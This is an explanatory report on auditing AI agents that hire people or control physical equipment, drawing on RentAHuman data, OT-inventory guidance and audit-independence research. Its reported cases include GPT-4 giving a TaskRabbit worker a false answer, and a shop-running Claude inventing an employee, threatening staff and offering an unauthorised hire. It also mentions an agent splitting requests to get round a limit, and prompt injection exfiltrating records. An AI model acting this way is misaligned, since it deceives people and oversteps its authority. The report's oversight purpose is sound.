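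GPT-4 had a lot of human help in hiring a TaskRabbit worker, though headlines such as Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* gave the model most of the credit. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) published record shows that a researcher carried out the model's browsing instructions and provided the account. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, a critical commentary, adds that ARC supplied a debit card with a $250 balance and told the model to get a human to solve the CAPTCHA. When another CAPTCHA later blocked the model, it planned to pass the problem to a copy of itself, and the researcher intervened. ARC's evaluation team later noted in *ARC Evals new report* that the result came from an earlier version of its testing method.

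The test therefore showed that a model could persuade a worker, but not that it could find and pay one unaided. The worker also did the job entirely on a screen. Current agents can operate a browser themselves, so an organisation that gives an agent an account and a payment card has already provided most of the help that ARC's researcher gave the model.

### A shop with human hands

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), people did physical work for an AI agent. The experiment was run with Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by letting them run businesses. For about a month, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude chose the stock, set prices, answered customers and asked Andon Labs' staff, who charged by the hour, to restock the shop when needed.

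An inventory of the shop's devices would have listed a fridge and a tablet but missed nearly everything the agent could make happen. The agent's own records would not have been a reliable substitute. It once claimed to have discussed restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. It later told customers it would deliver their orders in person.

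The shop lost money in that first phase. In the second, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the agent responded to a report of theft by offering an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. This was below California's minimum wage, and the agent had no authority to hire anyone. A stranger looking for work might have taken the offer seriously, but the staff knew they were dealing with an experimental AI.

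RentAHuman appears to have tried something similar in 2026. Y Combinator, one of its investors, mentions an "AI-managed laundromat" among the company's experiments in its online profile, *RentAHuman*, but gives no results. A laundromat would be harder to audit than a snack shop because it has hot water, heavy machines and people who can override both.

### How an agent hires someone through RentAHuman

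Software engineers Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) explains that people list their skills, location and hourly rate, and an agent searches the list through an MCP server or an API. The agent can write to one person directly or post a task, which the site calls a bounty, and choose from the applicants.

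Pkg Stats' *rentahuman-mcp* reproduces the server's documentation, which describes separate tools for searching, sending messages, posting tasks and accepting applicants. An auditor who found this server in an agent's configuration would know immediately that the agent could hire people, up to 500 for a single task. An agent can register with just a name and an email address, without a human operator, or a person can link it to their own account with a code. A linked account is better for an audit because it connects the agent to someone accountable for it.

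Payment provides another chance for a person to check the task. With a standard account, the agent receives a link to a payment page, and its operator pays before the work starts. The platform holds the money in escrow until the job is done. Enterprise accounts pay only after someone confirms completion, so work can start without a payment. An agent with its own means of payment might not need its operator at this stage either. The auditor should record the type of account and who can approve a payment.

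When the job is done, the worker usually uploads a photo marked with the time or place. According to Becher, the agent can check the photo itself and release the money. A dissatisfied customer can open a dispute, which freezes the payment until an administrator reviews it. In the documentation's example, the worker gets the money automatically two days after the deadline if the agent does nothing.

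An agent could therefore write the task, choose the worker and judge the result without anyone at its company reading any of it. ClawHub's *Rent-A-Human-Agent + Bounty Hunter* (2026), an automated review of instructions for hiring through the site, advises users to add explicit confirmation steps before letting an agent post tasks, hire or send messages. The reviewing software read the instructions but did not run them.

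### Many sign-ups, few finished jobs

RentAHuman's early numbers were hard to verify. Two days after the launch, the company claimed to have more than 73,000 people, but Wilkins, in *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies*, could see only 83 profiles. Mehta and Deshkumar cite 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and Becher reported more than 590,000 in March. By December 2026, the home page showed a count of 787,000 profiles.

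Tani told Becher in March that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs, or about one for every 107 people who had signed up. The site advertised about 11,300 active bounties at the time, but there were probably fewer separate tasks. When Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 public listings on 20 February, the home page showed 12,049 bounties, exactly the number of workers those listings sought. A request for 500 people to follow a social media account would count as 500 bounties.

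Only 295 of the 12,049 places (2.4%) had been filled, although another table in the same study gives the rate as 0.8%. The "completed" status was also unreliable, since 35 of the 37 listings with that status showed no filled places. An auditor would need the proof or the payment record to know whether any work took place.

Reece Rogers, a Wired reporter, spent two days looking for work on the site and earned nothing. Ars Technica republished his article as *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), and The Decoder summarises what happened in *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. No agent contacted Rogers even when he asked for only $5 an hour, so he began applying for tasks. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. He then accepted a job putting up flyers for 50 cents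 each. The contact changed the meeting point while he was in a taxi, and the flyers weren't ready when he arrived.

This is one person's experience from the site's first weeks, but it fits the wider figures and shows how much can go wrong between an agent's request and a physical result. For now, an agent that posts a task has much less control over the outcome than one that sends a command to a thermostat. That could change quickly if more of the registered workers found that the jobs paid.

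### Who posts the tasks, and why

Every task Rogers tried was advertising for AI companies. Many of the posts were not from agents. Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going* reported that people looking for remote work had filled the task board within a week.

Mehta and Deshkumar found that 204 of the 303 listings came through the ordinary website and 99 through the API or MCP server. Some of the 99 looked automated, such as 20 tasks that one account posted with a typical gap of 28 seconds. But a person can also use an API, and an agent can use a website, so the share that agents wrote could be higher or lower than a third. The site labelled the customer as human in 300 of the 303 cases, including all 99 that came through the API or MCP server, so its labels did not help.

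The most careful later count is in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026), which collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman. Two people independently read each listing, and a third settled disagreements. About a fifth of the listings were advertisements, offers of work or other posts that set no task. Of the 779 that set a task, 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the customer.

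Of the 779 tasks, 48.5% required physical action. That included 75% of those with an agent or bot label, compared with 44.7% of those from customers labelled human. Much of the agents' physical work was research fieldwork, which made up 30 of their 72 listings. The 72 listings came from only 20 display names, so a few busy accounts could explain the difference between agents and humans, and YeckehZaare does not treat it as confirmed.

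In February, by contrast, the platform marked 91.7% of listings as suitable for remote work. The market may have changed by May, but the two measures also differ, because a task can be both remote and physical, like the request Futurism found for a video of the worker's hand. An auditor who excluded every task labeled "remote" would probably miss some that have physical effects.

In Y Combinator's profile, the company says demand includes recording household chores to train robots, taking photos in shops and collecting supplies. These jobs are mostly harmless, but Mehta and Deshkumar also found requests that they classed as abuse, including account fraud and impersonation. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, warns against drawing general conclusions about how common abuse is until researchers have studied more platforms over a longer period.

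Rival sites offered little else to study. YeckehZaare found one listing on one of them and none on another, and by August the two sites had four in total. Agents with browsers can also hire people through ordinary job websites, as GPT-4 did with help, and these counts would not include that work.

### What an auditor could record

Suppose that a company lets its office agent hire people to set up meeting rooms. The inventory entry might look like this:

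| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Access | One platform account, linked to the office manager |
| Legal customer | The company, under terms its lawyer has checked |
| Spending limit | £40 a task, £200 a month, at most five people |
| Permitted work | Moving furniture and delivering supplies |
| Excluded work | Anything involving heating, electrics or locks |
| Approval | The office manager reads each task before it is posted |
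| Proof | A photo of the room, checked by reception |
| Platform's screening | Workers: profile verification. Tasks: unknown |

The limit on people exists because even a small budget can pay for many workers. The median price in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample was $25 per worker, so $200 would typically pay for eight people. At the lowest price, $1, the same budget would pay for 200.

Task categories are easy to collect. Glama, a directory of tools for agents, lists a hiring service whose records include each task's description, category, budget, deadline, expected result and payment method, and later its total cost. But because these categories, like Stein's categories of published tools, describe the job rather than the equipment, the office's entry also excludes work on heating, electrics and locks.

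The legal customer is harder to establish. An AI agent is not a legal person, so someone else has to be responsible for the contract. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), an Iranian lawyer suggests this could be the agent's developer, the platform or the company that owns the account, and argues that the law has yet to decide. The lawyer adds that an agent given a broad goal may write an instruction that nobody at the company foresaw or reviewed. An organisation can avoid some of this uncertainty by accepting responsibility in writing before its agent hires anyone.

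Precise instructions make a worker's job easier to audit, but a company that specifies every movement might take on an employer's duties. According to JURIST, the less room a worker has to use judgment, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee.

As proof of completion, 57.8% of tasks in YeckehZaare's sample called for written confirmation, 37.1% for a photo, 26.6% for a video and 10.7% for evidence of location. A written "done" is weak evidence of a physical change. A photo is better, but a picture of a tidy meeting room wouldn't show that the worker had blocked a fire exit with the spare chairs. Someone at the site could check both the room and the exit.

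Asking workers for more proof also reduces their privacy. Almost a third of the tasks included a request for evidence of the worker's identity, and some required a personal account or repeated checks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls for ways to authenticate evidence without invasive surveillance. For the meeting room, a photo of the furniture would be enough, and the company has no reason to ask for a photo of the worker's face.

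Platforms can screen workers, tasks or both. A writer for JURIST tried to register from Iran and learned that bounties were not available there, so the platform can enforce a rule before any work begins. But that rule was based on the worker's country, not on what a task might damage.

Mehta and Deshkumar tested simple screening of the tasks themselves, which they said the platform lacked in February. Their seven rules checked for features such as requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another service. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. They would probably be less accurate in practice, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after classifying the same listings. The study's six categories of abuse also contain only 35 entries, so at least 16 of the 51 correct flags are unexplained. Most importantly for an audit of physical effects, the rules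 targeted fraud, and the study doesn't show whether similar rules would flag a dangerous job.

Payment records also miss some work. One of the researchers applied for a task that involved following a social media page, did it and sent a screenshot, but the customer never accepted the application or paid. There would also be no payment if the office agent sent a message asking the receptionist to turn up a radiator. The auditor therefore needs the agent's messages as well as its spending records, and should list any staff who routinely act on its requests.

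### The worker's judgment

A hired person can notice things an agent can't. Someone sent to turn up the heating might find that the room is already hot, or that a child is asleep beside the heater. The worker can then stop, ask a question or refuse, and no one has to program this safeguard in advance.

Workers can catch harmful tasks only if they have enough information. The TaskRabbit worker asked a sensible question and received a false answer. On RentAHuman, workers see the description of a task but not the customer's wider aim, and in February they could not reliably tell from the labels whether the customer was an agent. A worker can recognise a task that is dangerous in itself, such as disabling a smoke alarm, much more easily than one that is harmful only because of what the customer plans to do next.

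Competition for work weakens the safeguard further. The typical listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample had 29 applications. If each applicant independently had a 90% chance of refusing a questionable job, the chance that all 29 would refuse would be only about 5% (0.9^29). Real applicants don't decide independently, and nearly everyone might refuse something obviously dangerous. Even so, one careful person's refusal may only delay the job until the agent finds someone less careful. The platform could help by recording refusals and pausing a task after several workers raise the same concern.

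Mehta and Deshkumar recommend that platforms disclose when a customer is an agent, warn workers about risky categories, and stop customers from closing a task without paying or formally rejecting the work. The last measure would also protect workers' judgment about whether to continue, since a worker who has already spent money on a taxi has a reason to finish the job whatever it turns out to be.

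Screening tasks individually can't reveal their combined purpose. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that filters need to consider combinations of steps that look harmless separately. A platform may have only some of the tasks, and each worker usually has one. The organisation that runs the agent can keep all the tasks in one log, along with the goal it gave the agent, and have a person review them together. It can also give every worker the name and phone number of someone at the organisation to call if, for example, they arrive to move chairs and find that the agent has asked for the fire door to be blocked.

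## How wide should an audit be, and how often must it be repeated?

Anyone planning an audit has to decide how much to cover and when to repeat it. A company that logs everything its office agent asks people to do can review those requests together. But the log won't cover a neighbouring company's agent, or a second agent that the accounts department set up without telling anyone. It also goes out of date when somebody gives the office agent a new tool.

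### One agent, one organisation or one sector

The narrowest audit covers a single agent, including its model, tools, credentials and the devices it can reach through them. The team that runs the agent can do this audit alone, because it can read the configuration, run tests and withdraw permissions. But an audit of one agent will miss harm that requires two. For example, if one agent is allowed to open a tank's inlet and another is allowed to close its outlet, separate audits could find both permissions reasonable, although together the agents could overfill the tank.

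An audit of the whole organisation would list both agents beside the tank. The owner can inspect the equipment and disconnect anything attached to it, but usually has no access to its suppliers' servers and has to obtain information about them through contracts.

An owner can also misjudge how much its equipment matters. In October 2026, staff at the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) published lessons from a year of cyber security audits at power companies. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, a summary by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes affiliates and outside firms that controlled several companies' generation from one point. Each company had rated its own systems as low impact, but the combined generation met the criteria for medium impact. An agent at that control point could have affected far more generation than any one company's inventory showed.

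A regulator can add up what the separate companies report. FERC also has the authority to act on the total, because the grid's security standards are mandatory. FERC (2026) had already approved baseline protections for low-impact systems that March, to reduce the risk from coordinated attacks on many of them.

A sector-wide audit covers each site in less detail, and it can miss sites that aren't on the regulator's register. FERC's staff found solar, wind and battery plants selling power before they had registered, including one that ran above the size threshold for more than a year. For home heating, manufacturers and assistant companies hold most of the records, so a regulator would first need the power to request them.

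The organisation is the best scope to start with, since it is the smallest in which someone can both see the equipment and disconnect it. Audits of single agents can then fill in the details, and a regulator can look for combined effects.

### What official guidance asks for

An organisation can base its inventory on *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity*, a voluntary guide to listing operational technology that CISA and eight partner agencies from six countries published in August 2025. The guide has five steps: set the scope and assign responsibility, identify the assets, group them, store the data securely, and keep the list current throughout each device's life. Staff should walk around the site as well as survey the network.

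The guide gives 14 fields high priority. Six identify the device: its asset number, role, manufacturer, model, operating system and location. Five describe its communications: its hostname, IP address, MAC address (an identifier for its network hardware), protocols, and ports and services. The other three are criticality, logging and user accounts.

Organisations can then group devices by function or by criticality, meaning how badly a failure would affect operations, safety or the organisation's mission. Devices that need the same protection form a "zone", and the communication links between zones are called "conduits". An auditor could use a map of the zones and conduits to see which zones an agent's commands pass through.

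CISA and its partners say the guide doesn't address risks to life, health, property or the environment, and none of the 14 fields records what a device can physically do. For a pump, an auditor would have to add the maximum flow, the tank's spare capacity and the date the cut-out was last tested.

A second set of guidance, *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, followed a month later, led by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It makes the asset inventory one part of a larger "definitive record", which also covers how the parts of a plant work together. The NCSC recommends starting with systems whose failure would do the most harm, those with many outside connections, and any that a third party can reconfigure or control directly. The last group would include a plant whose supplier runs an AI agent.

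The NCSC wants each asset rated for criticality, exposure and availability. Exposure covers how easily someone could find and connect to a device, including whether it is accessible all day or only when needed. Availability covers what would stop if the device were out of service. In the NCSC's example, a safety controller is crucial but has few connections. A firewall at the edge of the network matters less to daily operations but is more exposed, so staff might update it first. Exposure deserves similar weight in an audit of agents, because an agent may command a minor valve every few minutes and never touch the most critical one.

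### Where an agent fits in the inventory

Neither set of guidance has a separate category for AI agents, but an agent can fall under two existing ones. An agent with its own account on the device is a user, but if it uses an operator's login, the inventory will show only the operator. An agent that runs on a supplier's servers is also an external connection. For every connection, the NCSC asks for an approved business case and periodic reviews of whether it is still necessary.

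The NCSC sorts external connections by trust. It gives equal trust to other infrastructure operators that face the same threats and have verified protections, partial trust to the organisation's own office network, and low trust to suppliers. A low-trust system should not administer a more trusted one. If this seems unavoidable, the operator has to check that the supplier's security meets its own standards. A supplier's agent could therefore receive exported pump readings fairly easily, but would need much more scrutiny before it could change the pump's program.

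The entry for a pump controller at a small water company might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts | Four operators; one contractor; scheduling agent, with its own account | CISA |
| Criticality | High: fills the town's only storage tank | CISA and NCSC |
| Exposure | Agent can connect at any hour | NCSC |
| Connection | Supplier's cloud service; low trust; reviewed every six months | NCSC |
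| Logging | Commands, values and approvals, kept for a year | CISA |
| Physical effect | Up to 40 litres a second; separate float switch, tested in May | Added by the auditor |
| Agent | Model version, tools, date and result of last test | Added by the auditor |

Some of the computers involved are virtual machines, and a walk around the site would not reveal an agent running on one. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) explains that revised US grid rules will require companies to identify and track virtual machines and the hardware they share.

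### Fixed intervals in the US grid rules

The US grid has some of the clearest published deadlines for repeating checks. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards and FERC approves them. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) describes the latest approval, on 19 March 2026, of eleven cyber security standards that take effect on 1 April 2028. They include NERC's *CIP-010-5*, which sets three intervals:

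| Check | Systems | Maximum interval |
|---|---|---|
| Look for unauthorised changes to security settings | High impact | 35 days |
| Assess vulnerabilities, on paper or actively | High and medium impact | 15 months |
| Assess vulnerabilities actively | High impact | 36 months |

A paper assessment reviews documents and settings, while an active one probes the system. Until 2028, companies must follow NERC's *CIP-010-4*, which has the same intervals. *2025-06 Project Update* (Johnson, 2026) describes work on a sixth version, so the text may change again.

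AI models can change a great deal in 15 months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons would grow about 18-fold over a 15-month cycle (2^(15/3.6) ≈ 18), but only about 25% over 35 days.

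The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 131 days for the period since 2023 and 197 days for the whole record. Those rates would give increases of about 11-fold and 5-fold over 15 months. Even at the slowest of the three rates, an auditor returning after 15 months would probably find much more capable agents.

These figures mostly measure performance on software tasks, not access to equipment. An 18 times longer time horizon doesn't let an agent open 18 times as many valves, and may not help it get past a gateway that physically allows data to flow only outwards. The figures matter most for tests that an agent failed. For example, a model failed its attempts on AISI's Cooling Tower range in April, but a newer version had completed the range by May. An organisation that relies on such a failure should repeat the test within weeks or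 a few months, but it could inspect a relief valve on its normal maintenance schedule.

### Reviews after a change

Several organisations recommend or require a review when something changes, whatever the date of the last one. No single document covers every change that matters for an agent, but together they cover most of them:

| Change | Published recommendation or rule |
|---|---|
| New model or version | Decide which AI updates should reopen an access approval (Ampyx Cyber) |
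| New tool or actuator | Audit any proposal to expand what the AI can use (Sharkey and colleagues) |
| New login method | Authorise the change, then verify that protections still work (NERC) |
| New device | Update the inventory every time, even in an emergency (CISA) |
| New high-impact system | Assess it actively before it joins, with limited exceptions (NERC) |
| New network link | Make a business case and name a senior risk owner (NCSC) |

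The last rule comes from NCSC's *Secure connectivity for operational technology*, which also recommends asking whether a link would make the plant depend on an outside service. If a pump can't follow its schedule without the supplier's agent, operators will find it harder to disconnect the agent during an incident.

Model updates are the easiest of these changes to miss. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a supplier's update can change how an AI tool behaves without altering the configuration that the grid rules require a company to track, so the company's change process may never start. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* interprets FERC's audit lessons as a warning about this kind of gap, where a system can do more than anyone assessed. FERC's staff found that AI tools were increasingly common in grid companies' protected environments.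 Companies generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access.

An organisation could ask its supplier for notice of each new model version and record which version issued each command. It could also keep a short set of routine and misleading jobs and run the agent through them on a test copy whenever the version changes. If the supplier won't disclose versions, the organisation could run the same jobs every month.

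A review after a change can happen only if someone notices the change. Nobody would have reviewed the undocumented modems at US water utilities. With so many new tools available, staff are likely to connect some without asking. Reviews at fixed intervals can catch changes that were missed, so it is probably best to review known changes immediately, compare settings automatically every month, and walk around the site every year. *CIP-010-5* similarly combines reviews after changes with reviews at fixed intervals.

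### How independent the auditor is

An organisation that audits its own agents has the best access and the strongest reason to overlook problems. Professional codes usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 in three respects.

The first criterion is who controls the auditor. A team reviewing its own agent scores 0, and a second team in the same reporting line scores 1. An outside firm paid by the organisation scores 2. An auditor scores 3 only if someone other than the organisation appoints and pays it, and it has an enforceable right of access.

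The second is how many components the auditor shares with the agent, such as the AI model, tools and hosting. Two systems built on one model are likely to miss the same faults. Suppose an agent and an AI auditor each miss one fault in ten. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, the chance that both miss a fault is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is 0.1 and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. With no correlation, 1% of faults get past both. That rises to 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 10% at 1, where the auditor adds nothing. Adding more auditors of the same kind hardly helps, since at a correlation of 0.5 a panel of any size is worth no more than two independent auditors.

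Audits of physical equipment have an advantage here, because neither a technician who looks at the valve nor a simple level gauge uses the same model as the agent. A technician may still miss a fault that is hard for anyone to see.

The third is whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The agent's own account scores 0, and logs score 1 if the agent's provider could edit them. Higher scores require records that reveal later tampering or, for the top score, records from protected hardware that prevents fabrication.

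The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. If a regulator sends its own inspectors with unrelated tools, but the inspectors rely on what the agent reports, the audit still scores 0. This rule is sensible for actuators because even the best-qualified inspector can't tell from an agent's message whether a valve closed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander modelled an ordinary internal audit that used the company's own team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs. They calculated that it would detect 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure assumes that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's, and that the internal team would report a fault 60% of the time. Their finding that such an audit detects nothing in half of the fault types does not depend on either assumption.

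A high grade doesn't mean that the audit covered the right things. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what it left out. For example, a log of weekday pump commands provides no evidence about weekends, even if the log is perfectly protected.

### Records of what the agent did

An auditor needs records that the agent's software must create as the agent acts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, April 2026) lists five things an auditor should be able to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who or what was responsible, and whether the records are trustworthy.

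A log can contain every command and still lack the detail an auditor needs to reconstruct an action. For example, it might show that the agent called the pump tool but omit the flow it requested. The auditor also needs a record of refusals and retries. If an agent requests 50 litres a second, is refused, and then makes two requests for 25, it may have worked around a limit, but a log of only successful commands would show two ordinary requests.

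Missing log fields can also prevent an auditor from checking a rule. Suppose the rule is that a person must approve any flow above 30 litres a second. If the log doesn't record approvals, Nian and colleagues would call compliance undecidable for any larger flow, however many commands the log contains. The auditor should report that compliance is undecidable, not assume that the agent complied.

To establish responsibility, the log has to link the person who set the goal, each agent that passed the task on, the tool, and the service that carried it out. The thermostat events described earlier lack this link.

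Nian and colleagues grade the protection of records in four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can edit an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. The third links entries mathematically, so that altering one breaks the links after it. The fourth adds digital signatures that an outsider can check. Even a signed log may contain a false reading from a broken sensor, so the auditor should compare the log with readings from a separate instrument.

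Good records need not slow an agent down much. In the researchers' tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which would matter only inside a very fast control loop. Current software may need considerable work before it can keep such records. The researchers counted 617 security findings in six prominent open-source agent projects, and they take this as a sign that many projects lack the basic security that reliable records require.

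### Cost and the risk to live equipment

IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance* (2025) cites a survey in which only 42% of 620 IT and security practitioners said their organisation had an asset inventory programme. CISA and its partners call one field of the inventory, the list of ports and services, "extremely time consuming to develop and maintain" and suggest starting with devices that communicate outside the plant's protected network. Those are also the devices a supplier's agent is most likely to contact.

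The first version of the device list takes the most time. If a site has 400 devices and each takes half an hour, staff need 200 hours. If 2% of the devices change each month, keeping the list current takes about four hours a month. A site that stops updating the list for several years may have to spend much of the 200 hours again. The NCSC says much of the information is probably already in design documents, configuration files and the memories of long-serving staff, although someone has to check that it still matches the plant.

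Collecting the information can disturb a plant. The NCSC warns that active scanning, which sends messages to devices to see how they respond, can overwhelm old equipment and make it freeze or crash. It recommends using methods that each device's manufacturer has tested, scanning during planned maintenance, and telling the security team in advance. Passive monitoring, which only observes existing traffic, is safer but can miss a device that sends nothing during that time.

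NERC's rules allow companies to run active assessments in a test environment if they record how it differs from the real one. For an agent, the most important differences would be missing safety systems, simulated sensors and any tool that behaves differently in the test environment. If the organisation uses a second agent for the audit, it should give that agent read-only access and add it to the inventory.

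### Keeping the inventory from attackers

A complete inventory would help an attacker as well as the owner. The NCSC calls the definitive record a "high-value target", and a stolen copy could remain useful for years because industrial equipment stays in service for so long. Documents that reveal little separately can reveal much more together. The detailed entries that an audit of agents needs carry this risk because they put connections, physical limits and weak protections in one place.

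The owner should still collect the information, because attackers can search for it themselves while the owner remains unaware of the problem. CISA and its partners recommend keeping it in a central, protected database. The NCSC adds that if the plant's own network can't protect the record properly, the office network may be the better place for it, with extra controls on copying. People should see only what their jobs require and should need more than a password to reach the most sensitive parts.

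The same limits should apply to agents. An agent that schedules maintenance may need a pump's location and model, but not the plant's full connection map or its hazard studies. An agent that reads messages from strangers should have no access to the record, because a prompt injection could make it send the contents elsewhere.

Staff also need the record when the network is down. The NCSC recommends deciding in advance how staff would reach it in different kinds of incident, and keeping backups that ransomware can't destroy. A printed copy in a locked cabinet at the plant would meet part of this need if someone replaces it after each change.

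Regulators and the public also need some information, but rarely the whole inventory. FERC keeps its audits of individual companies confidential and publishes the general lessons without naming the companies. This protects the sites, but outsiders can't tell which company had a problem or whether it fixed it.

METR used another arrangement when it assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, but they know how much is missing. A plant and its auditor could agree on similar terms. The public report would give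 the audit's scope, date and conclusions, and a regulator could inspect the withheld details on site.
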